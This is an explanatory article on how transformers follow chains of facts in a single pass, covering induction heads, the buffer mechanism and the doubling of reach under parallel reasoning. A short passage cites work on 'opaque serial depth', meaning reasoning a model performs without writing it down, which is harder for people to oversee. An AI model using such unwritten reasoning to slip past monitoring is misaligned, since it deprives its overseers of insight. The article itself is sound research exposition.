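# Parallel and sequential reasoning in transformers: how several reasoning steps fit into one layer

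## Background: the chain task and what one layer can do

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. It uses the last vector in the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a pass. A model can use many passes on one question by writing out intermediate reasoning and reading it back, which is called chain of thought. When it answers immediately, it has only one pass, and the number of layers, L, limits how many operations it can do in sequence.

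A model with ten layers can chain together more than about ten facts, because it can join facts in different parts of the text at the same time. A later layer can then fetch the joined result whole.

### The chain task

Researchers study this with a task that contains little besides the chain. In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), every two tokens of the input form a fact, so [a][b] means "a leads to b". Facts that link end to end form a chain, but they appear in the input in shuffled order. A query token after the facts marks where on the chain to start. The correct output is the token k steps further along, where the experimenter fixes k in advance.

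Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, give a short example with eleven tokens:

1 2 6 3 2 4 3 5 4 6 4

The first ten tokens are the facts 1→2, 6→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6, which form the chain 1→2→4→6→3→5. The numerals are only names. The last token, 4, is the query token. One step from 4 leads to 6, two steps lead to 3, and three steps lead to 5. The sixth and seventh tokens are 4 and 3, but they belong to different facts, so their match with the two-step answer is a coincidence. Shuffling keeps each fact intact, and the chain has no loops.

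A network could do well on such inputs by memorising facts during training, so Wang and colleagues used different facts for training and testing. The second number minus the first leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5 in a training fact, and 2 or 3 in a test fact. A network that answers correctly in testing must therefore have taken the facts from its input.

The k-hop task of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, is closely related to the chain task. Its text has no separate facts, and any two neighbouring tokens can serve as a fact. Each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b" in one hop and to "c" in two. Hops never move rightwards through the text, whereas in the chain task the next fact may be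 on either side of the current one.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Each position in the row starts with the sum of two vectors, one for its token and one for its place. These vectors have d coordinates, where d is the width of the network (512 in the original model). Each layer updates every position's vector, first by attention and then by a small feedforward network.

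Attention moves information from one position to another. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. (Every position has a query vector, and the term has no special connection with the query token.) To update position i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each position j that i may read from, and divides it by a constant that keeps the numbers moderate. The result is a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

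$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. Because of the exponential, a position that scores clearly higher than the rest gets almost all the weight. With ten candidates, one scoring 10 and nine scoring 0, the highest-scoring one gets a weight of 0.9996. Attention then works as a lookup, and position i receives almost exactly the value of the one position whose key fits its query. Large models run several such attention heads side by side in each layer, while the small networks of Wang and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues have one.

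What arrives does not replace the old vector. The layer adds it on, through what is known as the residual connection, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information once added stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. A position can therefore pile up several tokens in its vector as the layers go by. The feedforward network works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It can rework what a position already holds, but it has no way to bring in anything from elsewhere. Only attention does that. (Layers also rescale the vectors, which makes no difference to the argument.)

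Language models of this kind also have a causal mask, which lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. The layer sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a weight of zero. The mask allows a model to train on predicting every token of a text at once, because no position can read the token it has to predict.

In the eleven-token example, the query token comes last, so it can receive information from every position. Position 4, where the fact 6→3 ends, cannot receive information from later positions, including positions 9 and 10, which hold the fact 4→6. The network can therefore combine these two facts only at position 10 or later. The mask also prevents all ten fact positions from receiving information from the query token, so any combination of facts at those positions cannot depend on where the chain starts.

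### Depth limits the number of sequential stages

Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and $x_i^{(0)}$ for its starting vector. Leaving out the rescaling, a layer with one head computes

$$u_i = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, V x_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad x_i^{(\ell)} = u_i + F(u_i)$$

where V is the matrix that produces the values and F is the feedforward network. The weights $w_{ij}$ also come from the vectors of layer ℓ−1. Nothing that goes into the update of position i comes from another position's update in layer ℓ. The hardware can therefore process all positions at once, which is a large part of what makes transformers fast to train. But no position can use what another computes in the same layer. If position 8 acquires something new in layer 2, position 11 can read it in layer 3 at the earliest.

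Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, tested how much this lowers accuracy. They gave networks short programs of 100 random statements that set, raised, lowered, tested and printed variables. Each change to a variable leaves its current value one layer further up, so a network with few layers soon has none left for the next change. With three variables, a standard transformer of four layers reached 33.7% accuracy. A modified version, in which each position can read the results of all layers at earlier positions, reached 99.1%, but it has to process the tokens one after another, even in training. Doubling the standard network to eight layers raised its accuracy only to 47.4%, and with five variables the deeper network did worse than the shallow one (29.1% against 37.5%). So having too few layers can't have been the only obstacle;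 the deeper network was presumably also harder to train.

A layer is not a single instant, of course. Sums, softmax and the feedforward network each take several elementary operations in a row. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count them, because reasoning that a model can carry out without writing it down is harder for people to oversee. For a standard transformer reading S tokens they arrive at roughly

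$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

elementary operations in sequence. With a width of 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, that makes 80 per layer. Doubling the width adds four to the 80; doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Across open-weight models the count goes closely with the number of layers, apart from some newer designs with recurrent parts. None of the 80 operations gives a position access to another position's new vector, however, so for following a chain the layer is the right unit. In what follows, one layer is one sequential stage.

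### Several steps in one stage

The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) accurately describes each attention layer as one synchronous round of communication among all positions. It then infers that a question with k hops usually needs at least k rounds, which confuses the number of steps with the number of sequential stages. The number of steps is how many facts lie between the query token and the answer, which depends only on the question. The number of sequential stages is how many operations have to wait for an earlier one to finish, which depends on how the network organises the work.

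Adding eight numbers shows the difference between sequential and parallel work. One person adding them one by one performs seven additions, and each after the first needs the previous total. Four people can instead add one pair each, then two of them add the four results in pairs, and one adds the last two. This still takes seven additions, but only three stages. For n numbers, the number of stages grows as the base-2 logarithm of n. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the same tree of pairs to count the depth of the sums inside a layer.

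Pairing works because the grouping of the numbers does not matter: (a + b) + (c + d) equals ((a + b) + c) + d. The same is true of facts. Joining 4→6 with 6→3 and then attaching 3→5 gives 4→6→3→5, and so does joining 6→3 with 3→5 and then putting 4→6 in front. Each joined segment can be joined to others. Sanford and colleagues prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of k is enough for their k-hop task, although they remark that it appears to need k steps.

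Other problems are hard to split up this way. In Fan and colleagues' programs, the effect of a statement such as "if x is 4, add 1 to y" depends on the value of x. Combining it with a neighbouring statement before x is known would require a table of outcomes for every possible value of x, and these tables grow quickly as the number of variables increases. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many problems, including physical simulations and sequential decision-making, are inherently serial, meaning that they cannot be split up efficiently. Such arguments rely on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved.

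For the chain task, the eleven-token input shows what a single layer can add. The question is now where three steps from 4 lead, and the answer is 5. "Reach" means the number of steps forward from the query token about which the query position has information. (Two matching rules, one based on place and one on shared tokens, determine which positions read from which.)

| After layer | Position 4 | Position 8 | Position 10 | Position 11 (query token) | Reach |
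|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6→3 | 3→5 | 4→6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6→3 | 6→3→5 | 4→6→3 | 4→6 | 1 |
| 3 | 6→3 | 6→3→5 | 4→6→3→5 | 4→6→3→5 | 3 |

The table omits what the positions collect about the part of the chain before 4. In the first layer, the second position of each fact takes in the first, and so holds the whole fact. In the second layer, position 8 takes in 6→3 from position 4, while the query position takes in 4→6 from position 10. Both transfers use vectors from the first layer, so neither depends on the other. In the third layer, the query position, which now holds 6, reads from position 8 and receives 3 and 5 together. This increases its reach from one to three, whereas adding one fact per layer at the query position would have increased it only to two.

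"Several steps in one layer" can only mean that the layer carries out one lookup and finds a vector containing a segment that an earlier layer has already joined. Within one layer, the query position cannot find 6, use it to find 3, and then use 3 to find 5, because its query vector is computed from its old vector before any value arrives. More attention heads would not change this, since every head in a layer starts from the same old vectors. Tian and colleagues build this restriction into their model of the process, in which all matches in a layer use the preceding layer's vectors and all transfers happen in parallel.

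Adding eight numbers in pairs takes no more additions than adding them in a row, but a transformer that joins facts in parallel does a lot of computation that the answer doesn't use. The fact positions can't access the query token, so the network has to join segments all along the chain, wherever the question might start. In the example, position 6 forms 1→2→4 in the second layer, which would matter if the query token were 1 but is useless when it is 4.

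## One step per layer: how two matching rules follow a chain

The simplest way for a transformer to follow a chain is to do every step at the query position. The first layer assembles the facts, and each later layer advances the query position by one fact. This scheme, called linear reasoning, needs only two kinds of lookup. In adjacent-position matching, a token attends to the one just before it, which the layer finds by position. In same-token matching, one position attends to another whose vector holds the same token.

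### Adjacent-position matching

In the eleven-token example, 1 2 6 3 2 4 3 5 4 6 4, the starting vector at position 10 contains the token 6 but no information about the 4 before it. To copy that 4, position 10 needs a query that matches the key of position 9 and no other. The tokens 4 and 6 have nothing in common that could produce this match, but each starting vector also contains a vector for its position.

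Write $p_i$ for the vector of place i, as a row of d numbers, and suppose that these vectors have length 1 and stand roughly at right angles to one another. Then $p_i p_i^\top = 1$, and $p_i p_j^\top = 0$ for two different places. The score of position i with position j is $x_i M x_j^\top$, where M is the query-key matrix, the product of the layer's query and key matrices. For N facts, Tian and colleagues build the first layer's matrix as a sum of products of neighbouring place vectors:

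$$M_1 = \sum_{r=1}^{N} p_{2r}^{\top}\, p_{2r-1}$$

Each term multiplies a column by a row, which gives a d-by-d matrix. For positions 10 and 9, the term with r = 5 contributes $p_{10}^\top p_{10} \, p_9^\top p_9 = 1$, and the other terms contribute 0. Position 10 scores 0 with any position other than 9. The token parts of the vectors add almost nothing to the score as long as they are roughly at right angles to the place vectors.

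If the matching position scores 1 and nine other candidates score 0, softmax gives the match a weight of only 0.23. The network therefore has to scale the matrix up, for instance by a factor of ten. The same applies wherever a score below is "close to 1".

The sum only pairs each even position with the odd position before it. If it covered all neighbours, position 3 would take in the token at position 2 and hold 2→6, which is not a fact in the input. Ordinary text has no fixed pairs, so summing over all neighbours would be the natural choice there.

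Once position 10 reads from position 9, it receives that position's value. It is convenient to keep writing vectors as rows, so that the value matrix stands on the right. Call it $W_1$ for layer 1, and write [a] for the vector of token a. Leaving out the place vectors, the second token of a fact a→b then holds

$$[a]W_1 + [b]$$

In the example, position 10 holds $[4]W_1+[6]$ and position 4 holds $[6]W_1+[3]$. The matrix $W_1$ marks the token that came before. Without it, position 10 would hold $[4]+[6]$, which equals $[6]+[4]$, so the order of the two tokens would be lost.

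The query position matches nothing in this layer, because no term of the sum has an odd position on the query side. All its scores are 0, so it receives an equal mix of everything in the input, which is weak enough to neglect.

### Same-token matching and the induction head

Layer 2 has to connect position 11, which holds [4], with position 10, which holds $[4]W_1+[6]$. With $M_2$ as the query-key matrix, the score is

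$$[4]\,M_2\,([4]W_1+[6])^\top = [4]\,M_2W_1^\top\,[4]^\top + [4]\,M_2\,[6]^\top$$

Suppose $M_2W_1^\top$ is the identity matrix $I$. The query-key matrix then undoes the label, and the first term becomes $[4][4]^\top$, which is 1 if $[4]$ has length 1. For a fact that starts with a different token, such as 6→3, the first term is $[4][6]^\top$, which is close to 0 because the vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles. The second term compares two unlabelled tokens through a matrix that matches unlabelled tokens with labelled ones. If $W_1$ turns vectors in unrelated directions, this term is also close to 0.

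That second condition matters because the token 4 also appears at position 6, where the fact 2→4 ends. Position 6 holds $[2]W_1+[4]$. The 4 there has no label, so it doesn't match, and the lookup finds the fact that begins with 4 instead.

Position 11 now receives the value of position 10, which the second layer's own matrix $W_2$ produces. Its vector becomes

$$[4] + [6]W_2 + [4]W_1W_2$$

The last term is a by-product. An output matrix that undoes $W_2$ recovers 6, the token one step from 4, so the two layers have followed one step of the chain.

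Interpretability researchers knew this pair of lookups from language models as the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by an attention head's behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and makes that token more likely as the next output. After "[A][B] … [A]", it makes [B] more likely, whatever A and B are. Earlier work by the same group had found such heads in attention-only networks with two layers, but not in networks with one layer. This fits the mechanism, because the second lookup depends on a labelled token that only an earlier layer can supply.

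Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training. In every model size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, when the networks also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small networks eliminated much of this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is correlational. Still, training on ordinary text produces both matching rules without a specially designed chain task.

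### From one step to three

Repeating the second layer's lookup in a third layer would not continue the chain. That lookup matches the unlabelled token at the query position, which is still 4, and it would fetch 6 again. The new token sits there as $[6]W_2$. The third layer therefore needs a query-key matrix that undoes the label on each side:

$$W_2\,M_3\,W_1^\top = I$$

The score between $[6]W_2$ at position 11 and $[6]W_1$ at position 4 is then $[6][6]^\top$, close to 1. The old [4] has no label $W_2$ for $M_3$ to undo, so it adds almost nothing to any score. Position 11 therefore receives $[3]W_3$ from position 4. In the fourth layer, $W_3 M_4 W_1^\top = I$ lets 3 be matched in the same way, and position 11 receives 5. The table follows the query position and omits the by-products.

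| Layer | Token that the lookup uses | Position it reads from | What that position holds | New at the query position | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no match | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | $[4]$ | 10 | $[4]W_1+[6]$ | $[6]W_2$ | 1 |
| 3 | $[6]W_2$ | 4 | $[6]W_1+[3]$ | $[3]W_3$ | 2 |
| 4 | $[3]W_3$ | 8 | $[3]W_1+[5]$ | $[5]W_4$ | 3 |

The lookups go from position 10 back to position 4 and then forward to position 8. The order of the facts doesn't affect linear reasoning, because the query token comes last and can read from every position.

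After any layer ℓ ≥ 2, the query position holds the token ℓ−1 steps along the chain, with the label $W_\ell$. The table shows this for ℓ = 2. If it is true for some layer ℓ, the next layer can use $W_\ell M_{\ell+1} W_1^\top = I$ to find the fact that begins with that token, and the end of that fact arrives with the label $W_{\ell+1}$. So L layers give L−1 steps. The first layer adds no step because the facts are not yet assembled, so the query position gets no information from them.

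The output matrix undoes only the last label, $W_L$, so a network of this kind answers questions with one fixed number of steps. The same four layers could answer two-step questions if the output matrix undid $W_3$ instead.

How much the network has to assemble depends on how the text splits into tokens. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network with one head per layer on a task in which each token is a pair of letters. The second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair, and the network has to follow one to four such hops from the last token. Every position holds a whole fact from the start, so h hops need only h layers. The trained network's attention patterns largely follow this linear scheme, with one lookup per layer until the network reaches the answer and the remaining layers carrying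 it along unchanged. Urrutia and colleagues note that models sometimes learn shortcuts that cover more than one hop per layer.

They also trained the network on a companion task in which each token is a number giving the distance to jump back, so the lookup depends only on position. The network trained on letters stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the one trained on numbers barely worked beyond its training length. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap on one-hop versions when they answered without written reasoning. At 100 tokens, all three were right more than 65% of the time with letters and less than 10% with numbers.

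Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. They analyse rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating queries and keys instead of adding position vectors. In their simplest positional head, the gap for n tokens is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, about 0.002 at 100 tokens. For same-token matching, a slow enough rotation preserves the gap over much longer inputs. But jumping a distance that varies from token to token is harder than always reading the neighbouring token, so the poor results with numbers are weak evidence of how well a first layer can pair adjacent tokens.

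### Buffers keep old and new results apart

By the fourth layer, the query position holds a sum of several tokens, $[4] + [6]W_2 + [3]W_3 + [5]W_4$, but each lookup must use exactly one of them. Each attention transfer labels what it moves by multiplying it by its layer's matrix, which puts it in a separate part of the vector, called a buffer. A lookup can then recover one token by reversing its label. For example, multiplying the sum by $W_3^\top$ turns $[3]W_3$ back into [3], while the other tokens end up pointing in unrelated directions.

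Without separate buffers, the second step would go wrong. After layer 2, the query position would hold the plain sum [4] + [6], which doesn't show which token was added last. In layer 3 it would therefore match the facts 4→6 and 6→3 equally well and receive tokens 6 and 3 with weight one half each.

For this to work, each matrix must satisfy $W_\ell W_\ell^\top \approx I$, so that a later layer can undo it, and the product of one matrix with the transpose of another must scramble its input. Large random matrices have both properties if their entries are scaled correctly. The buffers share the same d coordinates, so they interfere with each other slightly, and more in a narrow network.

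Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding How Transformer Perform Multi-step Reasoning with Matching Operation*, an earlier version of their paper on the buffer mechanism, used such random matrices to build an eight-layer network without any training. They set the first query-key matrix to the sum of neighbouring place vectors, and the others to

$$M_2 = W_1, \qquad M_\ell = W_{\ell-1}^\top W_1 \quad (\ell \ge 3)$$

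Putting these into the matching conditions gives products such as $W_2W_2^\top W_1W_1^\top$, which is close to $I$. The feedforward networks had weights of zero, so they had no effect. With a width of 10,000, the network gave the correct seven-step answer when the facts were in chain order, in reverse order and in shuffled order, and also on one input with irrelevant tokens mixed in.

Every input began with an irrelevant token because the first position creates a false fact. That position can read only from itself, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 however low the score. It therefore copies its own token into the buffer for "the one before", as if the input contained a fact leading from that token to itself. If the chain passed through that token, the lookup would split between the false fact and the real one.

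The construction shows that the two matching rules are enough for L−1 steps, even without the feedforward networks. It does not show whether training would produce anything like it, especially at a practical width.

### What a trained network does

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network with a width of 400 on 200,000 two-step questions, each with six facts and a query token. The network correctly answered 100% of test questions that used only tokens from the training data, and over 82% of those that contained new tokens.

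The network's first layer attends by position. When Wang and colleagues recomputed its attention from the position vectors alone, they got nearly the same pattern as with the full vectors. For the second layer, they took the vectors of all tokens and scored each unlabelled token against each token with the label $W_1$. The scores were highest where the two tokens were equal. The same was true in the third layer when they scored tokens with the label $W_2$ against tokens with the label $W_1$. The matrix products $M_2W_1^\top$ and $W_2M_3W_1^\top$ both looked like an identity matrix with some noise. Neither property was built into the network, so both were learned in training.

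Leaving out the feedforward networks and the rescaling did not destroy the matching pattern. This is reassuring for the derivation, which ignores both.

The near-identity matrices also explain how a network can match tokens it was not trained on. The training questions used only tokens 20 to 100 of a vocabulary of 201, and the other tokens kept their initial random vectors. If $M_2W_1^\top$ is close to I, the score of any two vectors x and y is close to their dot product, $xy^\top$. For random vectors with 400 coordinates, the dot product of two different vectors is typically about a twentieth of a vector's dot product with itself. The condition on $M_2W_1^\top$ concerns only the matrices, so it covers untrained tokens too, whereas a network that had memorised which of the 81 trained token vectors fits which key could not match a new one.

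Wang and colleagues confirmed this with random vectors from several distributions. Each vector still matched itself best, but untrained tokens scored only about half as high as trained ones. Lower scores leave more attention on the wrong positions, which may partly explain why accuracy fell from 100% to the low 80s.

A matching score for each layer summarises the pattern for comparing networks. It measures how much more strongly random vectors match themselves than one another. Because the vectors are random, a network can't earn a high score by memorising tokens. The score rises with test accuracy, which makes it more informative than training accuracy. Six three-layer networks differed in the size of their initial weights and in where they rescaled their vectors. All six answered every training question correctly, but their test accuracy ranged from 16% to 100%. Only the best network's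 settings gave high matching scores in both later layers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the others relied more on answers memorised in their feedforward networks. The link is not strict, since the second-best network reached 92% in testing even though its settings gave a low score in at least one layer. A layer with a low score can't cleanly match arbitrary vectors, but it could still perform a lookup that works for familiar tokens in new combinations.

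### Forcing a network to take one step per layer

Training does not reliably lead to linear reasoning. In 2026 an experimenter on an online forum described trying to get a small transformer to compose one step per layer, to compare how two designs solve a sequential problem. The first attempt used chains of signs, such as a = +1, b = −a, e = +b. The network quickly learned the task by counting the minus signs, which a single layer can do without following the chain.

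The second task was to combine the six symmetries of a triangle, where order matters. A table for a single step has 36 entries, while one for a whole sequence of six elements has 46,656. Even so, when training rewarded the correct prediction of every token, standard transformers never learned the sequential solution. Rewarding only the answer helped, presumably because it left the other positions free to hold intermediate results. Networks that reuse the same weights in every layer then usually learned the sequential method. Standard ones learned only part of it, in the last three layers, and not on every run.

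A standard network with eight layers and a width of 96 managed most of the sequence only after two further changes to training. Longer compositions appeared more often, in proportion to the square of their length, and training rewarded only the answer until accuracy reached 100%, then rewarded every token. The network kept using the sequential method after this switch. A second network, trained on the same data but rewarded for every token throughout, served as a comparison.

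Both networks gave correct answers, so accuracy could not show which method they used. The experimenter first applied the output matrix to each layer's vectors to see when each intermediate result became readable. In the network with the two-stage training, the six results appeared in layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which at best roughly matched one step per layer. The second result was barely above chance, and two results in the same layer suggest that the network had merged a pair of steps. In the comparison network, no intermediate result rose above chance, and the answer began to emerge in layer 3, too early for six steps in a row.

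The other test was to erase vectors. A sequential method needs each intermediate result at a particular layer but not afterwards. Erasing the vectors after that layer left the accuracy of both networks at about 100%. Erasing them at that layer ruined the sequential network's accuracy for most of the steps, but not the comparison network's.

The experimenter thought the comparison network had memorised the large table, but the tests don't rule out that it may have combined the symmetries in pairs, like the eight numbers in the addition example. This works because the symmetries can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. Three rounds would be enough, and the answer began to emerge in layer 3.

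## Joining facts at many positions at once: how the reach doubles

In linear reasoning, after the first layer, the positions that hold the facts only store them until the query position reads them. But every layer runs attention at all positions, so the fact positions can join their facts to neighbouring ones while the query position takes its first step. This is parallel reasoning, and it lets the query position cover several steps in one lookup.

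### Three steps in three layers

The smallest input that shows the gain has three facts in chain order, followed by the query token:

1 2 2 3 3 4 1

The facts 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4 end at positions 2, 4 and 6, and the query token 1 is at position 7. In three layers, linear reasoning gets two steps from 1, to the token 3, while parallel reasoning gets three steps, to the token 4.

| After layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 7 (query token) | Reach |
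|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1→2 | 1→2→3 | 2→3→4 | 1→2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1→2 | 1→2→3 | 1→2→3→4 | 1→2→3→4 | 3 |

The first layer forms the facts, as in linear reasoning. In the second layer, the query position matches on 1 and picks up 2 from position 2, while position 6 matches on 3 and picks up 2→3 from position 4. Position 6 now holds two consecutive facts, 2→3→4. In the third layer, the query position matches on 2 and reads this whole segment from position 6, gaining two steps at once, whereas linear reasoning would read only the single fact 2→3.

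In terms of matrices, the change is small. After the first layer, position 4 holds $[2]W_1+[3]$ and position 6 holds $[3]W_1+[4]$. The second layer has only one query-key matrix, and it has to serve two kinds of lookup. The query position has an unlabelled 1 and looks for a labelled one, while position 6 has a labelled 3 and looks for an unlabelled one. The sum $M_2 = W_1 + W_1^\top$ does both:

$$[1]\,M_2\,([1]W_1)^\top \approx [1]W_1W_1^\top[1]^\top \approx 1, \qquad [3]W_1\,M_2\,[3]^\top \approx [3]W_1W_1^\top[3]^\top \approx 1$$

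In each case the other half of the sum produces a vector in an unrelated direction, which adds almost nothing. Position 6 receives $[2]W_1W_2 + [3]W_2$ from position 4. (These tokens arrive at about half strength, because position 5 holds a bare 3, which matches equally well. Larger scores in the next layer can make up for that.)

In the third layer, the query position's newest token is $[2]W_2$. Position 4 holds a 2 with the label $W_1$, and position 6 holds one with the label $W_1W_2$, which shows that it has moved twice. Linear reasoning uses $M_3 = W_2^\top W_1$ and reads from position 4. With one more factor, $M_3 = W_2^\top W_1 W_2$, the lookup finds position 6 instead. An output matrix that undoes $W_3$ then gives 4, where linear reasoning would have given 3. (As before, an irrelevant token has to come first in the input, or the first position would act as a false fact 1→1.)

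### A trained network with as many steps as layers

Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose buffer mechanism underlies linear reasoning, came across parallel reasoning when they trained a transformer with too few layers for linear reasoning. It had four layers, enough for only three linear steps, yet it solved four-step questions. One of its layers carried out two reasoning operations on different pieces of information, so the three layers after the first covered four steps.

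The network also matched tokens less than the example above suggests. After one layer of token matching, its later lookups matched place vectors. Each position's vector contains a place vector as well as a token, and attention moves both, so two positions that hold the place vector of the same third position can match on it. Each token and place vector that reached the last position had passed through a different combination of value matrices, which served as a label that let the network tell them apart.

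Other researchers had already seen networks carry out more operations than they had layers. Sanford and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues of the LEGO task, in which a transformer applies a series of operations. But the order of those operations doesn't affect the result, so a network can find the answer by counting, without following a chain. The four-layer network couldn't use this shortcut, because the answer to a chain question depends on which fact follows which.

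Based on their observation, Wang and colleagues conjectured that the number of steps a transformer can take grows exponentially with its depth. They wrote rules for how information moves between positions and simulated them, without a network, on 1,000 random inputs. The number of tokens collected at the last position grew roughly exponentially from one round to the next. This shows only that exponential growth follows from the rules. The trained network went just one step beyond the linear limit.

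### The propagation rules

Tian and colleagues turned these rules into a mathematical model and replaced the simulation with proofs. The model ignores vectors and matrices and records only which tokens each position holds. It has five rules:

1. Before the first layer, each position holds its own token and nothing else.
2. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, because of the causal mask.
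3. In the first layer, the first token of each fact moves to the position of the second.
4. In every later layer, a position receives everything held by any earlier position with which it has at least one token in common.
5. A position keeps whatever it already holds.

All transfers in a layer happen at the same time. Rule 3 is adjacent-position matching, rule 4 is same-token matching, and rule 5 is the residual connection.

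If five earlier positions share a token with the receiver, Rule 4 gives it the full contents of all five. In a real layer with one attention head, the five would split the attention weight, so the receiver would get a scaled-down copy of each. A network can still recover the contents if the copies occupy different parts of a wide enough vector, and Tian and colleagues construct a transformer that does so. The rules therefore describe what the two kinds of matching can achieve when width is not a constraint.

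In another respect the rules look too strict. The four-layer network matched places, which rule 4 doesn't allow, and Wang and colleagues' original rules permitted three kinds of match in every layer: by token, by place, and between the two halves of a fact. A 2026 revision of Tian and colleagues' paper proves that the additional matches never extend the reach. Take the input

b c a b c d c

with the facts b→c, a→b and c→d and the query token c. After two layers, the query position holds b, c and d under the five rules, and a as well if all three kinds of match are available in both layers. But a lies behind the query token on the chain. In the forward direction the query position has d in both cases.

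The proof uses the fact that each position always holds an unbroken stretch of the chain. If the query position receives a token further ahead than any it held before, the sender's stretch must include the furthest token the query position already had. The two positions therefore share this token, and rule 4 would have covered the transfer anyway. The longer part of the proof shows that, under the five rules, some fact position always holds a stretch that is just as useful to the query position.

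### Why the reach doubles

Let $s_\ell$ be the number of consecutive facts that a joined segment is certain to contain after layer ℓ. The first layer forms single facts, so $s_1 = 1$. The claim is that after layer ℓ, for every fact in the chain, some position holds that fact and the next $s_\ell - 1$ facts, unless the chain ends sooner.

If this is true after layer ℓ, consider any fact on the chain. One position holds a segment of $s_\ell$ facts that starts with it. Another position holds the next $s_\ell$ facts. The first segment ends with the token that begins the second, so the two positions share a token, and in layer ℓ+1 one of them receives the other's segment. It now holds $2s_\ell$ facts in a row. (If a single position already held both segments, nothing needs to move.) Each layer thus doubles the length:

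$$s_{\ell+1} = 2s_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = 2^{\ell-1}$$

The query position works differently, because it starts with a single token and no fact. Write $r_\ell$ for its reach after layer ℓ, so $r_1 = 0$. In each later layer, it holds the token $r_\ell$ steps along the chain, and some position holds a segment of $s_\ell$ facts that begins with this token. The query position comes last, so it can always read that segment. Its reach grows by the length of the segment:

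$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + s_\ell, \qquad r_L = 1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{L-2} = 2^{L-1}-1$$

Linear reasoning uses the same lookups at the query position but leaves every segment at length one, so its reach is L−1.

| Layers | Reach with linear reasoning | Reach with parallel reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 127 |
| 10 | 9 | 511 |

Two layers give no gain, because the only lookup after the first layer finds single facts. From the third layer on, the gain grows quickly. The bound applies when the chain contains at least $2^{L-1}$ facts, or 512 for ten layers. On shorter chains, a deep network reaches the end earlier.

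The reach counts only steps forward from the query token. In the input 0 1 1 2 1, the query position collects the tokens 0, 1 and 2 within two layers, but its reach is one step, from 1 to 2. Information about 0 doesn't help determine where the chain leads. Tian and colleagues prove that the query position collects at least $2^{L-1}$ tokens, counting both directions. This minimum consists of the query token and the $2^{L-1}-1$ tokens ahead of it.

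### Why the order of the facts does not matter for this bound

Two segments that share a token can still be joined under the causal mask, because one is always at a later position in the input, and that position can read the earlier one. For example, suppose position 4 holds a segment and position 10 holds the facts that follow it on the chain. Position 4 can't read position 10, but position 10 can read position 4, so the joining happens at position 10. The derivation works as long as some position holds the joined segment.

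With the three facts in reverse, the input becomes

3 4 2 3 1 2 1

and the fact 2→3 now comes after the fact 3→4. In the second layer, position 4 picks up 3→4 from position 2. It holds 2→3→4, the same segment that position 6 held in the original order. The query position meanwhile picks up 2 from position 6. In the third layer, it matches on 2, reads from position 4 and gets 3 and 4 together. Its reach is again three.

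In a shuffled input, some joins happen at the position of the fact that comes earlier in the chain, and others at the position of the later fact. The reach is at least $2^{L-1}-1$ for any order, and exactly that for chain order. Some orders give a larger reach because a position can receive segments from both sides in one layer, so the reach can grow by up to a factor of about three per layer.

An output matrix can't necessarily read the information that arrives. The answer 4 reaches the query position with the label $W_3$ in the original order, but with the label $W_2W_3$ in the reversed order, where position 4 has already fetched it in the previous layer. A third layer that can find the segment in both orders also creates a conflict. In the original order, it would match both position 4 and position 6, so the query position would receive $[3]W_3$ and $[4]W_3$ in the same buffer, with nothing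 to show which is further along.

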